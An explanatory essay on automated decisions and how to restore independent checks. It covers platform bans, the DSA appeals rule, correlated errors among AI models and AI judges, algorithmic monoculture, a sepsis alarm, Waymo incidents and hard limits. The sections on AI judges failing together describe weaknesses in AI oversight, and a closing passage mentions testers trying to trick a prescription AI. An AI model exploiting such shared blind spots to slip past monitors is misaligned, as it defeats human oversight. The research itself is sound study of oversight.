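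The outside check worked badly as well. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes over account bans in June 2025, and these quickly became its most common type of dispute. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests from people banned from various platforms, and more than 5,000 were within its remit. To judge a ban, the centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the ban. Meta supplied this post in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post, or sent only the user's profile description.

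The centre could judge fewer than 150 bans across all platforms, and it overturned 35% of them. That is well below its rate for removed posts and suggests that many disputed bans were justified, though the few cases it could examine may not be typical. In most of the other disputes over bans, it ruled for the user by default, without seeing any evidence, and the platform could ignore the ruling.

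Meta said in March 2026 that people still make the final decision when someone appeals an account ban. For the first time, the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, is examining how the company disables accounts.

### The father whose photos Google flagged

Human review is not enough if the reviewer has only the information the software had. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen penis because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. A doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection cleared up. The father's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google, whose software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Kashmir Hill, who called him Mark, reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022.

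A human reviewer at Google looked at the photos and made the same mistake as the software. Google closed Mark's account and reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. Police in San Francisco obtained his data from Google, investigated, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but it again refused to restore his account.

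Google stood by its decision. It told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos and had also flagged a video in Mark's account. Reviewers have good reason to be cautious, because dismissing a correct warning could leave a child with an abuser. But the photo alone could not show whether it was taken for medical reasons. The police were a much better check because they could look at the circumstances, and the doctor could probably have settled the question with a phone call. Google had Mark's explanation when it rejected his first appeal, and it had the police's conclusion when it rejected the next one.

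Mark also lost much more than some photos. He used Google for his email and mobile phone service, so one decision cut off both. He then could not receive the security codes he needed to log in to accounts with other companies. His Google account was a single point of failure for all of these services.

### The EU's rule against fully automated appeals

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users challenge moderation decisions for free for at least six months afterward. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Software alone may still make the original decision to remove a post. The rule also covers complaints from people who reported a post that the platform left up.

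The law does not define how much supervision is enough. On a strict reading, a person has to consider every complaint. A company might argue that staff can instead supervise a program that recommends thousands of rulings, approving each with a click. That could meet the wording of the law while adding no more judgment than Cigna's doctors did in their 1.2-second reviews.

Platforms could have a person look at least briefly at every appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million appealed decisions across all platforms in two years. Spending one minute on each would take about 800 full-time staff, far fewer than Meta alone employs to moderate content for the EU. Careful review of a difficult case would take much longer.

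Platforms reversed 30% of those decisions, or almost 50 million. Appeals therefore work as a check for people who use them. The total does not show how many complaints a person examined, or how many were wrongly rejected. Platforms must publish error rates for their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes the first reports in a common format, due in February 2026. These reports make it easier to compare companies, but a low error rate for automated removals is little guide to the quality of the human review that follows.

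A reviewer also needs new information. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law. If the finding is right, a qualified person could review every complaint, as Article 20(6) intends, and still not learn that a photo was taken for a doctor.

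## Can AI models check one another?

A second AI model costs much less than a second human reviewer, so one proposal for restoring redundancy is to give the same case to several models and compare their answers. The answer stands if the models agree; otherwise, a majority vote or a person settles it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls one language model checking another a default method of AI oversight, but points out that two models may agree either because both are right or because both have made the same mistake.

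### Asking one model several times

The simplest check is to ask one model the same question several times. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the answers can differ, and taking the most common one removes some random errors. But every run uses the same trained network, so repetition doesn't fill gaps in what the model learned.

Suppose a model recognises one dangerous drug combination in 90% of runs and another in only 20%. If a hospital runs the model eleven times and takes the majority answer, it will almost always be right about the first combination. It will be right about the second only 1% of the time, compared with 20% for a single run. Taking the majority answer makes the output more consistent, including on questions the model usually gets wrong.

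Adding more voters does not solve this. If each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others, the variance of the share who are right shrinks towards zero as the group grows. But *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that when the voters' results have a correlation of ρ, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many voters there are. Using models from different companies is a more promising idea, and engineers tested the human equivalent forty years ago.

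### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

N-version programming means having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. Its supporters hoped that people working separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two universities to each write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

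Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of those possibilities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but unreliable when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics, not to the instructions. Every shared fault they analysed involved programs from both universities, so being taught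 at the same university could not explain them.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who advocated N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They said that the programmers were students working casually, the program was small and the testing was inadequate. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before anyone accepted the programs.

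*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that the experiment's programs failed in only 0.07% of cases on average. Only one UCLA experiment reported a rate that could be compared with this. Its rate was 27%, though its test cases may have been harder. None of the UCLA experiments the reply reviews had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test this, using 20 programs developed through a more disciplined process, and also found that failures were not independent.

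That is a strong answer to the main objection. The use of students is still a fair reservation, though Knight and Leveson doubted that professionals would necessarily share fewer failures. They also said that their result did not make N-version programming useless, and their figures support this. Majority voting among three programs reduced failures to about 40 in a million cases, from about 700 for a single program. The programs' published failure rates imply that a group of three would have failed about once if the programs had failed independently.

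### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They gave the original instructions to 23 models, using five coding tools, and asked each model to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

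On a million new cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far bigger than the smallest one that would contain them.

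The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several coding tools. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same cases. Using a different company's tool or another programming language therefore did not guarantee a different mistake.

They then tried every possible group of three programs, with a majority vote.

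| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million cases | 387 | 131 |
| Number with no failures | 27 of 48 (56%) | 11,844 of 17,296 (68%) |
| Failures of the worst one | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting can help despite the correlation because it removes any mistake that only one of the three programs makes. The worst program accounts for more than half of the average failure rate for single programs, and in a group of three the other two usually outvoted it. But voting can't remove a mistake that two members share. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. Of the possible groups, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18, and 5,452 groups failed, so the shared fault probably explains nearly all of these group failures.

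The number of perfect groups is less impressive than it looks. In 10,296 of the 11,844, at least two of the three programs had no failures of their own, so the group could not fail. Anyone who knew which programs were perfect could have used just one of them, but the 200 tests did not show which they were, because all 48 programs had passed. Voting is best understood here as protection against picking a bad program by accident.

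### Twelve models on 224 problems

Having several models vote is less useful if the user already knows which model is best. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Among programs that passed basic tests, average reliability was 88% for one program, 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five.

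Voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only about a quarter when all the programs came from the same model. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Even the strongest pair of models was only 97% reliable, compared with 98% for the best model alone.

Programs can fail in different ways for the same reason. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most made the same reasoning error of considering a grid's size but not how its contents were arranged. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones. This is a particular concern for safety because a backup is most likely to matter in unusual cases.

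The study did not include the largest models of its time, so its percentages may not apply to today's best ones. It also used problems of intermediate difficulty, where there were some mistakes for voting to correct but most programs could make a reasonable attempt.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Shared mistakes are common outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

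Chance is a low standard here because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who get a question wrong would probably also agree more often than chance. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question. It does show that when both models are wrong, comparing their answers often fails to reveal the problem. If they give different wrong answers, someone at least learns that there is a problem.

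Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. But more accurate models also did so, even when they came from different companies. *BioEVAL* (2026) also found that the strongest models tended to fail on the same bioengineering questions, and that the weak models that failed on different ones were too inaccurate to improve a vote.

Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, found that their stronger models had more distinctive failures because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. Both results may be right. A strong model pairs well with a weak one if it avoids the weak one's simple errors. But two strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where, as the Eckhardt–Lee model predicts, they tend to fail together.

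In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two perfect forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would therefore always have identical errors, although neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 reflects events that nobody could have predicted. Still, all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and averaging their forecasts would not have removed that shared bias.

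### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one model to grade another, which makes shared errors harder to notice. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as correct and marking other models against them. The judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It gave too little credit to more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

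Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A company that uses its largest model to check a smaller one from the same family may therefore overestimate the smaller one's accuracy.

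A panel of judges from several companies is an obvious remedy, but it may add little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

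The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9% of those. Rewording the question or making the models' answers more random did not make the judges more independent, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.9.

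Panels of people were worth about twice as many votes, from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions. But the method favours people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Any mistake that most people made therefore counted as correct. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

Choosing models from different companies can make their errors less correlated without preventing many joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims and used simple classifiers called probes to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type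 of probe, joint failures were slightly more common across families, even though errors were again less correlated.

The joint-failure formula given earlier explains this. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint failures, and the rest depended on how often each model was wrong. Joint failure rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing an accurate pair mattered far more than choosing models from two different companies.

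### Panels of models in medicine

Voting has done little to improve answers to medical exam questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models voted on 3,076 questions and got 88.0% right, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. The best committee of four got 89.4%, but the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), three smaller models scored 78.9% by voting, compared with 77.7% for the best single model. Having the models review one another's reasoning worked better than voting on their answers.

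Cases from real patients can reveal weaknesses that exam questions miss. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult cases, many with medical images. All seven missed a second fracture on one hip X-ray, and six recommended the same operation for a patient who needed treatment without surgery. The systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, modestly more than the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent. The results show that seven systems can confidently agree on a dangerous answer, but not how often all seven would fail together in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose unusual cases.

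Unanimous AI answers can often be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI-generated answers to each medical question. On three sets of questions, all eight answers agreed 55% to 59% of the time, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder exam, the answers agreed less often, but 79% of the unanimous ones were wrong. A clinic that sent a doctor only the questions with conflicting answers would have missed all of these errors.

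The researchers then gave the model documents that argued against each unanimous answer. Wrong answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time, and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. In one set of 746 unanimous answers, simply telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none. New evidence was therefore a better check than an instruction to disagree, but it left most wrong answers unchanged.

Disagreement can still be a useful warning. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), two models read the same chest X-rays, and their disagreements often involved subtle findings such as a slightly enlarged heart. A radiologist could give those images more attention. But when both models were wrong, the patients typically had several problems at once, and such patients have more to lose from a missed diagnosis.

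Choosing models carefully can improve a panel. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but they also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions without a majority answer. This is useful if an expert can take the unanswered questions, but much less so if the panel has to decide everything itself.

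Comparable evidence on harmful posts is scarce. Meta's published rates of wrongful removals do not show how many mistakes its second-opinion models have caught. A direct test would give the second model the first system's mistakes and count how many wrongly flagged posts it cleared and how many missed threats it flagged.

### How to measure whether a second model is independent

The most direct test is to run all the models on the same cases with known answers and count how often they fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that if every model gets a question wrong, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can get it right. On 330 maths problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%.

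Correlations between pairs can't settle the matter for three or more models. Suppose that three models each get two of four yes-or-no questions wrong, and that any two of them share exactly one mistake. The correlation between each pair is then zero, but there are two possible outcomes:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models wrong if all three share a mistake | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
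| Models wrong if each pair shares a different one | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, a majority vote gets three questions right, but all the models give the same answer to the question it gets wrong. In the second, the vote gets only one question right, but the models disagree on every question it gets wrong, so a person who reviewed the disagreements could find all the errors. An organisation therefore has to test the models with the rule it intends to use, whether that is a vote or a referral to a person.

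Such tests need many cases. Chen's 5.2% rests on only 17 joint failures, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a similar audit for doctors and AI, and notes that current reporting standards for clinical AI don't appear to require one. A hospital may therefore have an accuracy figure for each of two products but no information about how often both miss the same patient.

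Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors when nobody knows the right answer. They give each model two statements that can't both be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both statements, both have accepted the same false one. But if both models have the comparison backwards, their answers are consistent and the check misses the shared error, so a low score isn't evidence that the models are independent.

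A hospital choosing a second model can judge it by how many of the first model's misses it catches and how many false alarms it adds. If it catches few of those misses and the first model is already the best available, a vote between them could make decisions worse. A second model is more likely to be worthwhile if a doctor can order another scan or test when the two disagree.

A second model could also reveal a fault that affects only the first. When the badly set threshold in London made one AI flag far too many women, a different company's model might have kept flagging its usual number. Someone comparing the two could have noticed the problem even if no human had read the scans. But new X-ray equipment, one likely cause of that fault, could have disrupted both models at once. The hospital would need to repeat its test whenever it changed its scanners or updated either model.

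## Is one system used everywhere more dangerous than many fallible people?

Even a hospital that checks each of its decisions carefully faces another risk if every other hospital uses the same software. When thousands of doctors make mistakes separately, the mistakes affect different patients, and a patient whom one doctor fails can see another. A shared program repeats its mistake wherever the same kind of case comes up. Researchers call this reliance on one system monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

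Suppose that 100 hospitals each use a different program, and each program has a 1% chance a year of developing a fault that harms 10 patients. On average, faults harm 10 patients a year. If all 100 hospitals use the same program, the average is the same, but no one is harmed in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 patients are harmed in the remaining year. The shared program is worse if 1,000 cases at once do extra damage, for example by filling every intensive care unit. But a fault that appears in 100 places is easier to notice, so someone might stop it before it harms all 1,000.

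### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even if it never malfunctions. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

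In an invented example, Anna is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 4 and Carl is worth nothing. Each firm's staff usually rank the three correctly, but 20% of the time they miss Anna's strengths and rank her last. The algorithm makes this mistake only 6% of the time.

If both firms rely on their staff, and the staff make mistakes independently, Anna goes without a job only when both firms overlook her, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If only the first firm overlooks her, it hires Ben and the second firm hires her. If both firms use the algorithm, either both overlook her or neither does, so she goes without a job 6% of the time. The two firms therefore lose the best candidate more often with the algorithm, even though it overlooks her less than a third as often as either firm's staff does.

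The firms will probably adopt it anyway. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | The other firm uses its staff | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 6.80 | 6.52 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 7.36 | 6.70 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and average 6.70, although they would have averaged 6.80 if both had kept relying on their staff.

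Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two fairly general conditions, this trap exists however accurate the staff are. There is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the staff, that both firms would choose, and that leaves them worse off overall. Not every shared algorithm has this effect. In the example, one that overlooked Anna less than 4% of the time would do better than the two sets of staff.

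### Do the same people get rejected everywhere?

Kleinberg and Raghavan were mainly concerned with the quality of the people hired. A job seeker's worry is that every employer will make the same mistake about her. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this "outcome homogenization" and proposed a way to measure it. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share that every system would fail if the failures were independent. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three will fail 0.1% of people. If the real figure is 1%, the score is 10.

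They then tested whether systems with shared parts score higher. On three datasets that researchers use to study fairness, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Training only a final layer on the shared model led to more shared failures than adjusting the whole model. These were laboratory tests, so they couldn't show how often real employers reject the same people.

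Several of the same researchers later studied real decisions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose algorithms judge applicants by how they play online games. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Independent decisions would have left roughly 3% without one, since the algorithms turned down about 42% of applications on average. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, also more than chance would predict.

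The shared vendor may not explain all of this. Unrelated employers also tend to reject the same weak applicants, just as two mammogram readers who never confer tend to miss the same difficult cancers. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, where the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the fictional applicants were about equally appealing by design, which removed a major reason for companies to agree. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reports a similar problem in studies of language models, where much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others.

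Even pymetrics did not shut anyone out completely. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But an applicant would have needed to submit about 25 applications to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected every time, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Different language models are also far from acting as a single decision-maker. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) compares 50 of them on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The models were clearly similar, but it was rare for every model to decide against the same person. Even rewording the prompt changed some of a single model's decisions. Applicants would lose most of the benefit of this variety if employers all bought the same model.

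### The case for a shared algorithm

Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that critics overstate the dangers of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) first addresses the fear that rejection by one firm will mean rejection by all. If 90 firms have one job each and 100 people apply, ten people will end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though using different algorithms changes which ten. With a shared algorithm, once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, and so on until all 90 jobs are filled.

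On this view, the pymetrics figures don't show that a shared vendor left more people without jobs, because the employers presumably filled the same number of positions. Kathleen Creel, who worked on both hiring studies, argues that applicants get a chance at a job only if the algorithm passes their applications to a human. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began, and that passing the screening is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

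They also consider whether a shared algorithm might shut out a whole group, such as people of one race. One algorithm is more likely to rank a group last than 90 separate ones are to all do so. But separate algorithms can leave people jobless without ranking them last, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second may lose each job to a different person. Sharing one algorithm is more dangerous if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, and safer if none is.

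They also argue that a shared algorithm may be easier to inspect and correct. If it treats a group unfairly, that is visible in a single ranking. When firms use many algorithms, the outcome depends on how the algorithms interact, and even on which firm hires first.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms can bring more information to a decision, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem. The theorem assumes that separate evaluators make independent mistakes, but people share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates. If the correlation between the two firms' mistakes about Anna were 0.3, both would overlook her 8.8% of the time, and the shared algorithm would be the better choice.

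Firms could also share an ensemble, which combines several algorithms into one. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates whose true quality the firms could only estimate. Firms that shared a single estimate made the worst hires. Firms with separate estimates did better, and firms that all used the average of those estimates did best. Sharing an ensemble is still a monoculture, but each decision draws on every firm's estimate. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building one may be impractical, because someone has to collect the separate estimates first.

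The objection they find perhaps most compelling is that people may never discover a shared system's mistakes. If the system underrates a certain kind of candidate, nobody hires them or learns how good they are. Hiring limits this problem because firms that miss out on the top candidates have to try others further down the list.

### Why a missed diagnosis is different from a lost job

Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, and their argument about exclusion does not apply there. A firm with a vacancy has to hire someone, so once one candidate is hired, the next in the ranking has a better chance at the remaining jobs. Hospitals do not have a fixed number of diagnoses to give. If a program mistakes a woman's tumour for normal tissue, another hospital using the same program will probably make the same mistake, however many other women it has diagnosed.

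Film awards are a closer comparison, and Hedden and Raghavan discuss them as an exception. Every jury can choose the same actor, so fewer actors would win if all the juries used one ranking. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit this, since people would stop watching ceremonies that all had the same winners. Hospitals have much less reason to differ from one another.

The damage depends on how many missed patients get a second test. In another invented example, 1,000 people have a disease, and half of those the first hospital misses later go to a second hospital, which repeats the test.

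| Programs the hospitals use | Missed at the first hospital | Still missed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Different programs with unrelated misses | 100 | 55 |
| Different programs with a correlation of 0.6 | 100 | 82 |
| The same program | 100 | 100 |
| The same program, but twice as accurate | 50 | 50 |

If the hospitals run the same program on the same test results, going to the second one achieves nothing. But a shared program that misses half as many cases does slightly better than even fully independent ones. It also helps people who never seek a second opinion, who tend to be poorer and less educated than those who do. In practice, a second hospital often orders a different test or sees the patient when the disease is more advanced, so it can catch some cases even with the same program.

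Some evidence suggests that shared failures in medicine affect certain patients more than others. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study in which three AI models and two dermatologists assessed 656 images of skin lesions. On darker skin, the models were right together or wrong together more often than expected if their errors were independent. On lighter skin, this happened slightly less often than expected. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones. A person with dark skin would therefore have gained less from trying a second model than a person with lighter skin. The study included only three older models and two dermatologists, so its findings are preliminary.

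Combining models can't always solve the problem, because an ensemble can't supply knowledge that all its members lack. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how far developers can use one dataset to train models that make different errors. Retraining with different random choices can help when a failure depends on those choices, but not when the data lacks the relevant cases.

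Suppose a condition affects 1 in 10,000 patients and every developer trains on the same 10,000 randomly chosen records. The records have a 37% chance of including nobody with the condition, in which case every model may miss it. If five developers each collected their own 10,000 records, the chance that all five sets lacked a case would be under 1%. The simplest remedy, though, might be to pool all 50,000 records and give everyone the same better model.

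### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

A shared tool can go a long time without a proper outside test. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted Epic's warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by the time Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their evaluation in 2021. Epic had reported that 76% to 83% of the time, the system would score a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't. At Michigan the figure was 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

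The system missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and it was even less useful as a second check on doctors. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183, or 7%, whom doctors had not treated promptly. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the system to their own patients before relying on it.

One weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the alarm was partly based on their own suspicions. The system supplemented doctors and nurses rather than replacing them. Its false alarms took up their time, and it may have falsely reassured some of them, but the study did not measure whether it harmed patients.

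In 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. This partly supports Hedden and Raghavan, because one study at one hospital gave hundreds of others a reason to check their alarms, and one company could offer all of them a better version. If each hospital had built its own system, each system would have needed its own study.

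But someone had to do that study, and by then hospitals had been using the system for years. A hospital that compared itself with its neighbours might have seen nothing unusual if they all had the same weak alarm. Part of the remedy was Epic's advice to train the model locally, which moved hospitals away from a single shared model.

### Three Waymo cars in one closure

Waymo's driverless cars made a shared mistake that was much easier to see. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active roadworks closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused driverless freeway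 rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not cover. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries occurred in the roadworks incident.

Human drivers also enter closed roads by mistake, but no regulator could find everyone liable to do so and take them off the freeway within two weeks. One decision was enough to do that with Waymo's cars. Similarly, researchers corrected the badly set mammography threshold in London by changing a setting instead of retraining dozens of readers.

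Distributing a correction to every car is easier than finding one that works, and an inadequate fix reaches the cars as quickly as a good one. Waymo paused freeway rides in May because of problems with roadworks, reported more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones in June, and resumed the rides later in the year. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the regulator found incursions continuing despite an earlier restriction and attempted fixes.

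Waymo's overall record is still much better than that of human drivers. In September 2026 the company said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The figures cover 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026) and imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

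That is Waymo's own analysis, but an independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

A shared fault would have to cause more than 800 additional injury crashes over 271 million miles to cancel Waymo's advantage, and the roadworks incidents fall far short of that. This is good evidence that a shared system need not be more dangerous than many separate people. However, an average over all kinds of driving is weak evidence of how the cars behave in roadworks, where a single mistake at freeway speed could kill several workers. The regulator could reasonably restrict freeway driving while still allowing the cars on city streets.

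Waymo's figures suggest that the pause also made any passengers who switched to human-driven cars more likely to be in a crash that injured someone. But they could still make the journey, because there were plenty of human drivers. If a country's hospitals had all adopted one program to read mammograms and let their human readers go, they could switch off a faulty program just as quickly, but they might have too few people left to read the scans.

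## How can independent checks be built back in, and what do the rules require?

An organisation that automates a decision can protect it by adding a human reviewer or a second AI model. It can also set limits that the AI can't exceed, collect evidence that the AI did not have, or test whether its reviewers still notice mistakes. Most rules on AI oversight require only that a suitable person be involved.

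### Limits the AI cannot override

The cheapest protection is often a fixed rule that runs outside the AI. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. A pharmacy's software can block every prescription for daily methotrexate for arthritis, however confident the AI is. Like the Therac-20's interlocks, such a rule still works when the main system has gone wrong.

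Doctronic's renewal pilot in Utah has several limits of this kind. The AI can renew only about 190 drugs, and it can't change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. So even if a patient talked the AI into approving an opioid, the drug should not be dispensed.

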